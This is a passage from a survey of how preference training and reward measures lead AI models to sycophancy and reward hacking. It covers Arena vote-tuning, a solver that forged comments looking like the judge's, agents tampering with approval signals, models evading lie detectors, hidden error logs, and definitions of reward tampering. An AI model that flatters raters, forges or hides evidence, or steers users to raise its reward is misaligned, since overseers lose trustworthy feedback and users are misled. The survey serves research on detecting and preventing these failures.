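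This study did not distinguish annotators' preference for flattery from their preference for agreement when the user was right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, used an AI grader to judge how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. It examined HH-RLHF, votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a set of choices by annotators in five countries. The table shows how often the preferred reply agreed with the user more than the other reply did, minus how often it agreed less, in percentage points.

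| Comparisons | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| User makes a valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| User makes an invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

People favour agreement only in some cases, and much of that preference is reasonable. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where voters strongly favoured agreement with bad moral or interpersonal claims. Those voters were judging replies to their own messages, as ChatGPT users do when they click thumbs up or down, whereas HH-RLHF annotators were playing the part of a user. That may explain the difference, but the three datasets also contain different questions and replies. Some categories may be small, since the researchers report any with more than 100 comparisons.

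A reward model can learn the wrong thing even from reasonable preferences. If users are usually right, the replies they prefer will tend to both agree with them and be correct, and the reward model may learn to reward both qualities. The same ambiguity let the reward model of Hahm and colleagues learn a bias that its rater did not have.

### Models before and after preference training

A model may also be sycophantic before anyone trains it on preferences. Sharma and colleagues found that some kinds of sycophancy grew while Claude 2 was being trained with its reward model, but sycophancy was already present when that training began.

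*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) traced sycophancy through three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. Three tests measured whether each copy abandoned correct answers under pressure, echoed users' opinions and flattered people who asked for advice. Preference training raised sycophancy scores in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the sycophancy was already present by the time the models had been trained to imitate example answers.

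The largest late increase in the tendency to echo opinions came from a training stage that used no preference data. OLMo 3's rate rose from 81.8% to 93.5% while it was trained on problems with automatically checked answers.

These results count against the idea that sycophancy comes mainly from preference training, but they do not rule out an indirect effect. AI models wrote many of the example answers, and those models had themselves been through preference training, whose influence Yang and colleagues could not trace. Preference training also had little room to raise some scores, since SmolLM3 already echoed users' opinions 91.8% of the time. For all three models, the preferred answers in the training data were slightly more sycophantic than the rejected ones, by a measure based on the models' internal activity. The three models also learned from fixed sets of comparisons rather than from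 repeated training on live users' clicks.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 commercial models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, on 3,298 messages designed to invite undeserved agreement. Failure rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Developers train most of these models on human preferences in some form, so the range suggests that such training does not inevitably lead to a high failure rate.

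They also added a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message. The failure rate rose in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average and by 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Because the message stayed the same, this is causal evidence that information about a user can increase sycophancy, as OpenAI suspected ChatGPT's memory did. However, the profiles were synthetic and designed to match the messages, so the effect of real memories may be smaller.

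### Votes that rank models and train them

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that visitors to Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, learn which two models they compared only after voting. Arena fits the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes and publishes a ranking, which companies use to promote their models. Companies can also train on the votes, so the same judgments can be used both to train models and to evaluate them.

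In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in Arena's ranking. Arena later said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (The Decoder, *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, in which its answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The version Meta released publicly ranked below several older models. The contrast suggests that tuning for votes can raise a ranking considerably, but Meta did not publish how it had tuned the experimental version.

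In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of a seven-billion-parameter model on the same amount of data, but varied the share that came from Arena contests. They then compared the copies with a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of prompts from Arena, using GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a knowledge test |
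|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The Arena data more than doubled the win rate without improving general knowledge. But the models may have learned what Arena visitors ask as well as what they like. About a fifth of the prompts the researchers received from Arena were duplicates or near-duplicates, and training on them could improve a model's answers to similar prompts. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The researchers also found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on Arena before releasing Llama 4. Choosing the best of many versions can raise a score even if none of them is trained on the votes.

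### How much style explains

Arena's own researchers have tried to separate style from substance. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added the differences in style between two answers to the usual formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left[(r_A - r_B) + \sum_f \gamma_f \Delta_f\right]}}$$

Here $\Delta_f$ is how much more of a feature, such as length or bold text, answer A has than answer B, and $\gamma_f$ is how strongly that feature goes with winning. $r$ is the model's strength after adjusting for these features. Length had the largest effect, and several small models with long, decorated answers fell in the ranking. Arena's *Sentiment Control* later applied the method to tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and the experimental Maverick dropped once the formula adjusted for tone and style. Arena has shown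 the style-adjusted ranking by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026).

The adjustment assumes that style is separate from quality, which may be wrong. A longer answer may be more complete, and headings can make it easier to use. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied about 137,000 votes on a French government site. Noticeably more bold text raised the odds of winning by 11%, which would turn an even contest into a 53% chance. Adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. It also lowered the ranking's correlation with a broad index of ability tests from 0.72 to 0.64. If style were only a distraction, the adjustment should have raised that correlation.

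Citations show more clearly that voters can favour appearance over substance, because a reader can check whether a source supports a claim. *Search Arena* (2025) collected over 12,000 votes on answers from models that search the web. According to the summary in *SciArena* (2025), *Search Arena* found that voters preferred answers with more citations, whether or not those citations supported the text. A model trained on such votes could easily win more of them by adding irrelevant sources.

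Voters on SciArena, which covers questions about scientific literature, preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) also found that people marked down answers whose citations did not match the reference list. Perhaps people who know a field, or expect to rely on the sources, look at them more carefully. If so, developers could weaken the incentive for models to give poor citations by choosing such raters.

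### Testing for cause

OpenAI could have tested its own explanation by training eight versions of the April update, one for each combination of the three changes it named, and giving them all the same sycophancy test. Comparing two versions that differed only in the thumbs signal would show that signal's effect, and comparing all eight would show whether the changes did harm only in combination. Repeating the training with different weights on the signal would show whether sycophancy rises with the weight. Outsiders cannot run these experiments without the click data and the training code.

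A simpler experiment is missing for leaderboards. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang proposed randomised trials of length and formatting, and Zilinskas and colleagues also call for varying presentation while keeping content the same. To find out whether a model learns to exploit voters' preferences about presentation, researchers would then have to train it on the votes and measure correctness as well as approval.

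Showing that a model had learned a strategy rather than a general habit of agreeing would take further evidence. A strategy should depend on who is likely to reward it, as it did for the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users. There is a hint of this in the tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues. When given no user profile, the 14 models gave undeserved agreement to 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% of messages from those who welcomed it. In the human preference data, people also favored agreeable replies more strongly when the user seemed closed to disagreement.

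The models may have learned from ratings that agreeing with certain people leads to higher scores. They may also have picked up the pattern from ordinary writing, since people also tend to give way to someone who does not tolerate disagreement. Running the same test on a model before and after preference training would help distinguish these explanations.

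## Studies that change what the rater sees or hears

To find out why training produces misleading answers, researchers can change one feature of the rating process and train again. If the misleading behaviour disappears, that feature was probably part of the cause. Belief-aware training reinterprets ratings after people give them, and filtering with a judge model removes bad examples. Other experiments give raters more evidence before they rate, or change which action they rate.

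### Rating after the consequences

In the *RLHS* experiments, chatbots advised simulated customers choosing products, restaurants or online courses. Each customer had three options and one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television. The chatbot had a list of each option's features, with some left unspecified, but the customer had to ask the chatbot about them.

The researchers scored how much each decision benefited the customer. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that failed the requirement scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. If suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, the cheaper one scored 1 and the other scored 0.77.

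A larger language model played the customers and compared the service at two shops. In ordinary training, it compared them right after the conversations. In the hindsight version, it compared them only after choosing a product and learning whether the purchase met the requirement.

When small shopping chatbots were trained with ordinary PPO, customer satisfaction averaged 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average benefit was −0.71, so customers would have done better to buy nothing. When the chatbots were trained with hindsight feedback, satisfaction averaged 0.41 and benefit 0.18.

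The researchers then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people. Each person went through one shopping scenario with prepared replies from one of the chatbots, and gave a rating before and after learning the outcome.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
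| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on wanting to return the item | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same for both chatbots, so a developer who collected only those could not have told which one was misleading people.

Hindsight can work with an imperfect simulation of the outcome, but the simulation must ignore the chatbot's sales talk. Otherwise, the chatbot could make the forecast more favorable by exaggerating. When the researchers simulated outcomes with the small chatbot's own underlying model, the benefit was still 0.12.

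Customers could still be wrong about the options they did not buy. In one case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two had them, one at $950 and one at $770. The hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only the $950 dishwasher, and the customer bought it. Learning that this dishwasher had adjustable racks would not reveal that the cheaper one did too.

Slow consequences are another difficulty. *RLHS* gives a limit on the error that remains when a rater sees $N$ steps of the outcome. If each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, and rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, the estimated difference between two policies is off by at most

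$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1 - \gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, this is 9 points with no hindsight, 1.1 with 20 steps and less than 0.05 with 50. A simulation would have to be very long to show a harm that takes years to appear.

Although *RLHS* treats bad forecasting as separate from hidden information, customers in these tasks forecast badly because they did not know a fact about the product, which hindsight revealed. The experiments therefore show that missing information was part of the cause, but they do not show whether hindsight helps people who know the facts and still predict badly. Williams and colleagues simulated a bingo player who rated the chatbot after gambling and enjoying it, and hindsight would not help in that case.

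### An opponent who looks for mistakes

A rater without the time or skill to find a mistake might recognise it once somebody points it out. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this idea at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). One Gemini model worked on competition-style maths problems, and a weaker Gemini model, in place of a human rater, judged whether its final answers were right. The researchers used the true answers only to measure accuracy.

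In the debate version, the solver's model also played a critic, which argued against each solution before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times. The solver earned the share $r$ of votes in its favour, and the critic earned $1 - r$.

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver learned to add comments made to look as if the judge or a critic had written them, and about 90% of solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

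With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. The peak was only slightly higher than without a critic, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak, because developers who lack true answers cannot tell when to stop training.

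Some of that stability may come from slower learning, since the debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate and trained the solver on only half of each batch.

Simply giving the judge more to read did not help. The solver learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge saw two solutions side by side than when it saw one, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. RLHF usually relies on paired comparisons too, so it may have the same problem, though people may not make the same mistakes as a model judge. Critics that did not train alongside the solver brought no improvement either, which suggests that the critic has to keep adapting.

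The critic can also mislead the judge. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, so the researchers limited it to between 50 and 150 words. Even with the limit, late in training it rarely said that a solution was right, although some versions of its instructions told it to. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable.

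Kenton and colleagues expect critics to exploit judges unless developers restrict the critics. They cite a study by Wells and colleagues from the same year, in which debate training raised accuracy but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. They point out that the model in that study could already solve most of the problems before training.

Evidence on whether debate helps human judges is mixed. In early experiments on QuALITY, the set of reading questions that Wen and colleagues used, short debates did not significantly improve people's accuracy. Later work found that debate helped when skilled people argued the two sides, but not when GPT-4 did.

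### Signals from inside the model

A model's internal activity can sometimes reveal a lie that isn't apparent from its answer. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) describes a way to use such signals while collecting preferences. Researchers train a simple classifier on the internal activity behind a small set of answers known to be truthful or deceptive, then use it to check new answers. An expert rates the answers it flags, and a cheaper rater, who is easier to fool, rates the rest.

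In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested the method on models with up to 405 billion parameters. They simulated both raters with fixed scores: 2 for a lie the detector missed, 1 for a truthful answer and −1 for a lie it caught. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the simulated raters prefer a missed lie to a truthful answer 73% of the time and a caught lie to a truthful answer 12% of the time.

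If the detector catches 90% of lies, lies win $0.1 \times 73\% + 0.9 \times 12\% \approx 18\%$ of comparisons, where 73% and 12% are the win rates of missed and caught lies. A reward model will learn to penalise both kinds if it cannot distinguish them, but will learn to reward missed lies if it can. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* acknowledges that the method leaves this incentive in place, since a lie that escapes the detector and pleases the cheaper rater still scores best.

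Larger models were more honest after training. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers in a one-billion-parameter model to 14% in the largest. Hollinsworth and colleagues think this was partly because larger models were less deceptive before reinforcement learning began. It was not because larger reward models penalised undetected lies more. With less sensitive detectors, they favoured such lies more strongly than smaller ones did.

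For the policy to end up honest, the detector had to catch nearly all lies and training had to keep the policy close to its starting point. The detector also had to be trained on answers similar to those it would later check. Otherwise it often flagged truthful answers, in some cases more than half of them. Penalising every flagged answer worked about as well as having an expert rate the flagged answers.

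Every comparison in these experiments paired a truthful answer with a deceptive one, and such pairs are rare in real preference data. The model also had the relevant facts in its instructions, so it could in principle recognise its own lies. A detector may be less useful when a model is bluffing, as the failed probe in the experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests.

### Several measurements of one outcome

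A model that has to falsify several measurements may fail to falsify one of them, and the disagreement between them then reveals the tampering. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four sets of test cases based on this idea.

In one set, a short program puts a diamond in a vault, and further code tries to steal or protect it. Three checks test whether the vault holds something as shiny as a diamond, something as hard as a diamond, and something called "Diamond". In one case, the diamond is stolen, but a hard rock remains in the vault and new code rewrites the other two checks, so all three results are still positive.

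The task is to distinguish such cases from those in which the diamond is still there, without being told the truth about any difficult case. Roger and colleagues also supplied simple cases known to be free of tampering. They trained a classifier on a model's internal activity to separate these from cases in which the checks disagreed, and hoped it would also recognise tampering that every check had missed. The classifier beat the simplest methods on three of the four datasets but did worse than them on the fourth, where the task was to judge whether programs that passed their tests were really correct. No method was reliable across all four.

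Later work has not produced a general detector. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* argues that detecting tampering is more likely to succeed than training a strong model on a weaker one's labels in general. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many ways of spotting unusual internal activity. Some worked well on particular tasks, but none worked across all their models and tasks. A reviewer commenting on *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, the researchers' summary of the 2023 work, doubted that developers could build robust, redundant measurements for most important tasks.

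Hiring more raters may not provide independent measurements. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, programmers accepted 48% of the trained model's wrong programs. If three programmers made independent mistakes, all three would accept about 11% of them. But they would read the same tangled code and might try similar tests, so the real figure could be much closer to 48%. Running a program on a larger set of tests would add more independent evidence than another reader.

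### Rating an action other than the one carried out

Another approach changes which action the rater judges, without changing the judgment itself. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to train agents that could interfere with their own feedback, for example by making a user easier to satisfy. At each step, the agent picks two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor about the other, called the query. Training then makes the query more or less likely, depending on the supervisor's approval.

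Suppose an agent can either work, which deserves 1 point, or press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 points to whatever score arrives next. If the supervisor rates the action carried out, working earns 1 and pressing the button earns 10, so training favours the button. With a separate query, the scores are:

| Action carried out | Score if the query is "work" | Score if the query is "press the button" |
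|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 0 |
| Press the button | 11 | 10 |

In both rows, asking about work scores one point more than asking about the button. Pressing the button still inflates the score, but by the same amount for both queries, so training gradually favours asking about work.

In the general case, let $\delta(s,k)$ be the approval that query $k$ deserves in state $s$, and let $c$ be the distortion caused by the action carried out. The average training update is

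$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\delta(s,k) + c)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\right]$$

Here $\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)$ is the direction that makes the query more likely. The distortion drops out because it is independent of the query and this direction averages to zero.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated world where agents collected apples. The distance between two blocks represented the score, and the agents could push the blocks. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning tampered in 78% of episodes. Among agents trained with a policy-gradient method on immediate approval, the rate was 18% without decoupling and 6% with it. The rate was also 6% for an agent whose score was out of its reach, presumably from accidental bumps. Much of the improvement therefore came from using immediate approval, which removed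 the incentive to plan ahead for chances to tamper. A trained network supplied the approval, so the experiment does not show how well people would judge actions that were never carried out.

The team also tried using a detector to penalise tampering. The detector caught all tampering by an agent trained without it. But a new agent trained with the penalty learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered in 84% of episodes.

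### Influence by action and influence by reading

Decoupling fails when the text being rated itself persuades the rater. If an honest reply deserves 1 point and a flattering one 0, but flattery leads anyone who reads it to add 10 points, the flattering reply scores higher.

| Reply sent to the user | Score if the query is the honest reply | Score if the query is the flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
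| Honest | 1 | 10 |
| Flattering | 1 | 10 |

The flattering reply scores nine points higher whichever reply the user receives. The distortion now depends on the query, so it no longer cancels out. A supervisor can judge the button without anyone pressing it, but has to read a reply to judge its wording.

Some influence by action also escapes decoupling. Uesato and colleagues assume that an action distorts all scores equally, and they acknowledge that this fails for "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise approval specifically for themselves. Converting Bob to conspiracy theories in the example from Carroll and colleagues is one. Suppose Bob starts each step as his ordinary self and rates the query after the action has taken effect. If the policy shows him conspiracy theories with probability $p$, the average scores are

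$$\text{show: } -100(1-p) + 100p \qquad\qquad \text{do nothing: } 10(1-p) - 100p$$

Showing them gets a higher score once $p$ exceeds about 35%. Training makes the behaviour rarer below that level and reinforces it above. Without decoupling, training would favour conversion from the start, so decoupling can help even here if the policy rarely converts people at first. Uesato and colleagues likewise suspect that their method may still work when self-aggrandising actions are rare enough.

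An experiment with people could separate the two routes. Researchers would randomly assign raters to talk to different chatbots, then ask every rater to score the same new replies. If talking to one chatbot raised the ratings of all replies equally, decoupling would remove that chatbot's advantage. If it raised ratings only for replies like the chatbot's own, it would have changed what the raters favoured. If raters who had not talked to any chatbot still overrated a reply, reading it would have influenced them.

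Annotators do not live with a reply's effects, so ordinary annotation already blocks much of the influence by action. Users who click thumbs up or down do live with those effects, so both routes of influence are open.

Hindsight and critics can reduce an answer's influence on the rater who reads it, because they give the rater evidence from another source. Removing that influence completely would mean never training on a person's reaction to text that person has read. Uesato and colleagues mention a design by Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) in which the system never learns from feedback on an answer that a human supervisor has seen. The score must then come from something other than a reader, such as a later check of whether a prediction came true. No such check is available for much of what people ask chatbots, including how to handle a quarrel with a friend.

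## What "tampering" means, and how each definition treats a misled rater

Decoupled approval removes an agent's reason to press a button that inflates its score, but not its reason to flatter the person rating it. Most researchers would call pressing the button tampering, but they disagree about flattery and most other ways of misleading a rater because they define tampering differently. The label matters in practice because developers need a better measure if a model has exploited a flawed one, but a better measure may fail in the same way if the model has interfered with the measurement process.

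Five cases bring out the differences:

- An agent keeps a failed installation out of the log that the rater reads.
- A model defends a wrong answer with real fragments of a passage that seem to support it.
- A chatbot steers a user into a habit, such as online bingo, which the user enjoys and which raises later ratings.
- A model's better answers also contain a bias, so raters who choose quality select the bias too.
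- A model threatens to harm the rater unless the rating is high.

The threat is hypothetical, but it makes a useful benchmark because almost any definition of tampering should include it.

### Breaking the conditions that a reward depends on

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives the most detailed definition. It describes an agent's reward as the product of an implemented reward function, which turns information about the world into a number, and a mechanism that supplies this information. The user may also have a way to update the function. Developers hope that the implemented function matches the one they intended, or eventually will, but this depends on assumptions. These may include that the agent leaves the function alone and that users correct it when it is wrong. An agent tampers with the reward function if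 it influences the function by making one of these assumptions fail.

If $\Theta_t$ stands for the settings of the implemented function at time $t$ and $\Theta_*$ for the intended settings, the observed and intended rewards in state $S_t$ are

$$R_t = R(S_t; \Theta_t) \qquad\qquad R^*_t = R(S_t; \Theta_*)$$

The agent maximises the first and the developers care about the second. The agent can raise $R_t$ by doing the task, which changes $S_t$, or by changing $\Theta_t$.

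Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated agent whose task is to bring diamonds, but not rocks, to a goal area. Its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks at first. Visiting the user corrects this, but the agent can also change the reward settings by stepping on certain tiles. To meet the conditions, the agent must neither avoid the user nor step on those tiles. An agent that maximises its observed reward violates these conditions, makes rocks and diamonds worth one point each, and collects both. If the goal area then holds one diamond and two rocks, the agent receives 3 points for a result worth −1 under the intended reward function.

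They use the term "feedback tampering" for influence on how people train or update the reward function. An agent does this if it avoids the user who would correct it or forges an update from its manufacturer. The threatened rater fits this definition well, because the ratings that train the reward model no longer reflect what the rater thinks, as any developer would have relied on them to do.

The steered user probably fits too. Everitt and colleagues mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotions to get more "likes". They consider this "one instance where present-day algorithms already tamper with their reward process" if the hypothesis is true and the algorithms' task is to serve useful content. The bingo player's case is much the same, because the chatbot changes the person whose approval provides the reward.

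The bundled bias is harder to classify. When the reward model is trained on comparisons between the policy's own answers, the policy influences it, and this could count as tampering if the developers had assumed that good answers would appear both with and without the bias. But Hahm and colleagues also saw the bias grow when they selected answers with reward models that other teams had trained. The policy had no influence on those models, so by this definition it could not have tampered with them.

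Whether misleading a rater counts as tampering depends on which conditions the developers had in mind. Everitt and colleagues say that these typically include the agent not tampering with the program or the feedback, which makes the definition partly circular. They also acknowledge that nobody can identify tampering from an ordinary description of states, actions and rewards. Someone first has to mark part of the environment as the reward function and state which conditions should hold. That is easy for coloured tiles in a small simulated world, but developers who hire annotators rarely write down whether they assume that raters have accurate information or only that raters report their honest impressions. Misleading a rater breaks a condition under the first assumption but may not under the second.

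### Changing what the reward function sees

An agent can also leave the reward function alone and interfere with the information it receives. Everitt and colleagues call this input tampering. They write the observation that reaches the reward function as

$$O_t = O(S_t; \Theta^{O}_t)$$

where $\Theta^{O}_t$ describes how facts relevant to the task show up in the observation. Some variation in this relationship is normal. A robot's view changes when it turns its head, for example. The agent tampers if it pushes the relationship outside the range its designers intended, as a self-driving car would if it exploited a GPS bug to appear to be at its destination.

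Their rough test is to imagine changing a relevant fact and check whether the observation would change too. In the installation example, suppose the agent installs the drivers and stops. Now suppose instead that it also tries to install CUDA and fails. With normal logging, an error message appears. With errors suppressed, the log is the same in both cases, so the agent has cut a link between the facts and the rater. This is input tampering, unless the user considers suppressing messages routine, as people who write scripts often do.

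The cherry-picked argument weakens a similar link. If wrong answers usually come with weak arguments, a rater can use the quality of an argument as evidence about the answer. That evidence becomes less useful when a model finds convincing fragments for wrong answers. But every argument involves some selection, and the people who judged such arguments had the passage in front of them. One-sidedness is outside the intended range only if the developers wanted a balanced account, and they plainly didn't want one in a debate, where each side argues for one answer.

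### Exploiting the process or modifying it

In a comment on Armstrong's *Defining AI wireheading* (2019), Everitt draws a simpler distinction. Reward hacking is any case where the observed reward differs from true performance. It is reward gaming if the agent exploits a flaw in the process that computes the reward, and reward tampering if the agent modifies that process. The agent might tamper with its reward function, its observations or the preferences of a user who gives feedback. The last case clearly includes the steered user.

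By this distinction, the cherry-picked argument is gaming because it exploits a weakness the rater already had. The bundled bias is gaming too, because training exploits a flaw in the reward model, which has learned to favour the word "AI".

An agent that hides an error is harder to classify. The comment lists interference with observations as tampering. The 2021 paper also counts input tampering as reward tampering, which it says excludes gaming, but it later calls input tampering "a specific variety of gaming". The agent could therefore be tampering, gaming, or both.

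Williams and colleagues, whose simulated chatbots hid failed bookings and encouraged gambling, use the words differently again. They call manipulation and deception extreme forms of "feedback gaming". In the same paper, they warn that systems trained to maximise a reward have an incentive to influence its source, which is close to how Everitt and colleagues describe tampering.

### Whether the user belongs to the reward or to the world

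Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, classify steering a user as "transition tampering" rather than reward tampering. In a typical recommender system, the reward function is a fixed rule that turns clicks or likes into numbers. Steering a user leaves that rule unchanged but changes how the user will respond to the next recommendation, which is a fact about the environment. The term refers to the rule that describes how an environment moves from one state to the next. They note that Everitt and colleagues acknowledged the possibility of transition tampering but wrote much less about it.

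Their own term for the problem is "user tampering". A recommender exploits user tampering if it makes any recommendation that it would not have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on people's preferences. They demonstrated this with a simulated recommender that chose 30 political articles for each user from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. In the simulation, articles from the opposing side made users more loyal to their own side. For left-wing users, the recommender first inferred their leaning, then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on. It exploited user tampering with every type of user except centrists.

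Showing right-wing articles first can increase the total number of clicks from a left-leaning user. One simulated user began by clicking on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones, and polarisation could raise the first figure to at most 75%. At the starting rate, 30 left-wing articles would get 12 clicks. If ten right-wing articles were enough to raise that rate to 75%, those ten would get 1 click and the next 20 left-wing articles would get 15, for a total of 16. Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into the simulation, so it shows what a recommender can learn when such an effect exists, not how strong the effect is in real people.

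The disagreement matters in practice because several remedies for reward function tampering assume that the states the agent observes contain no information about the user's true preferences. A recommender cannot meet this condition, because it learns from how people react. Kasirzadeh and Evans also consider scoring recommendations by a model of the user's original preferences. Like the initial reward objective that Carroll and colleagues examined, this can hold people to preferences they no longer have.

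Their argument works best when the reward is a count of clicks, and is weaker for RLHF, where people's judgments train the reward function itself. Their diagram also implies that some deception is harmless, because they regard any route from a recommendation to a reward as intended and safe if it doesn't pass through the user's opinions. A misleading headline that gets an immediate click seems to take such a route.

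### Feedback the agent can reach

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the simulated world of apples and movable blocks in which decoupled approval was tested. It separates two assumptions developers usually make about feedback. Feedback is accurate if what the designer supplies represents what the designer wants, and secure if it reaches the agent unaltered. Inaccurate feedback leads to gaming, and insecure feedback leads to tampering.

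In their example, an AI manages an economy, and its reward combines unemployment, inflation and other indicators. Sacrificing something important that the indicators leave out is gaming, while influencing how surveys count the unemployed is tampering.

In their notation, a supervisor supplies the feedback $D_{t+1}$ in answer to the agent's query $K_t$, and the agent receives

$$\tilde{D}_{t+1} = c(S_{t+1}, K_t, D_{t+1})$$

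where $c$ is a corruption function that depends on the state of the world, including the supervisor's state of mind. For a personal assistant, corruption is the difference between the preferences a user reports and the user's idealised preferences before any manipulation. An assistant that gets its user hooked on addictive games, because this makes the user easier to please, is therefore tampering.

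Misinformation can also count as corruption, depending on the type of feedback. Kumar and colleagues imagine a supervisor who relies on inaccurate news. The supervisor's approval is badly corrupted, because better information would change it. If the feedback were the supervisor's bank balance, the false belief would not affect it. By the same reasoning, the hidden error and the cherry-picked argument corrupt a rating but not an automatic check of the software or the answer. The bundled bias does not corrupt the feedback, because the raters report their real preferences and the mistake occurs later, when the reward model infers their reasons.

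Kumar and colleagues measure corruption as the difference between the feedback sent and the feedback received. They admit they have no principled way to tell whether an agent has actively tampered or merely failed to preserve the conditions under which feedback works. In their example, an assistant increases the magnification on a user's screen, which mainly helps the user but may also make parts of the feedback survey harder to notice.

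### A causal route around the objective

Krakovna and Kumar (2019), in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart’s Law*, define tampering by its causal structure. Let $U^*$ be the true objective and $U$ the measure that stands in for it. Normally, the objective affects the measure, as when a correct program gets a good rating. Tampering means raising the measure through some other variable, $W$:

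$$U^* \rightarrow U \leftarrow W$$

This makes tampering a case of causal Goodhart, in which an agent raises a measure by a causal route that bypasses the thing measured. Krakovna and Kumar list the settings of the reward and observation functions and the human feedback data among the candidates for $W$. They classify specification gaming as extremal Goodhart instead, meaning that the measure and the objective normally rise together but diverge when an agent pushes the measure to an extreme. Their example is a boat in a racing game that circles endlessly, hitting the same targets for points.

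The diagram fits a misled rater. $W$ is what the log shows in the hidden-error case, the choice of fragments in the cherry-picked case, and fear in the threatened rater's case. Each raises the rating without improving the work. For the steered user, whether the habit counts as tampering depends on which standards define $U^*$. If the developers keep the user's earlier standards, the habit raises the rating without meeting them. If they adopt the later ones, the user's enjoyment is part of the objective.

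The bundled bias looks more like what Krakovna and Kumar call regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for a measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the objective. But once the reward model has learned to reward the biased word itself, adding the word raises the score directly, and the case looks more like causal Goodhart.

Taken literally, the diagram covers too much. Bold text, a confident tone and irrelevant citations can all raise a rating without making an answer more correct, but few people would call bold text tampering. Even the circling boat fits the diagram, because it raises its score without finishing the race. Krakovna and Kumar distinguish gaming from tampering partly by saying that gaming exploits flaws in an objective's design, while tampering exploits flaws in its implementation, such as a bug that lets an agent overwrite its reward. This distinction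 is hard to apply to human raters, because a rater's haste could be a flaw in the plan to use hurried people or in how those people carry it out.

### Taking over a narrow channel

Armstrong writes about wireheading, which originally meant direct electrical stimulation of the brain. Everitt and colleagues mention an experiment in which rats could press a button to stimulate their own pleasure centres, and some forgot to eat and sleep. According to Armstrong, an AI wireheads if it manipulates a "narrow measurement channel" instead of moving towards its goal, and the channel then no longer measures that goal.

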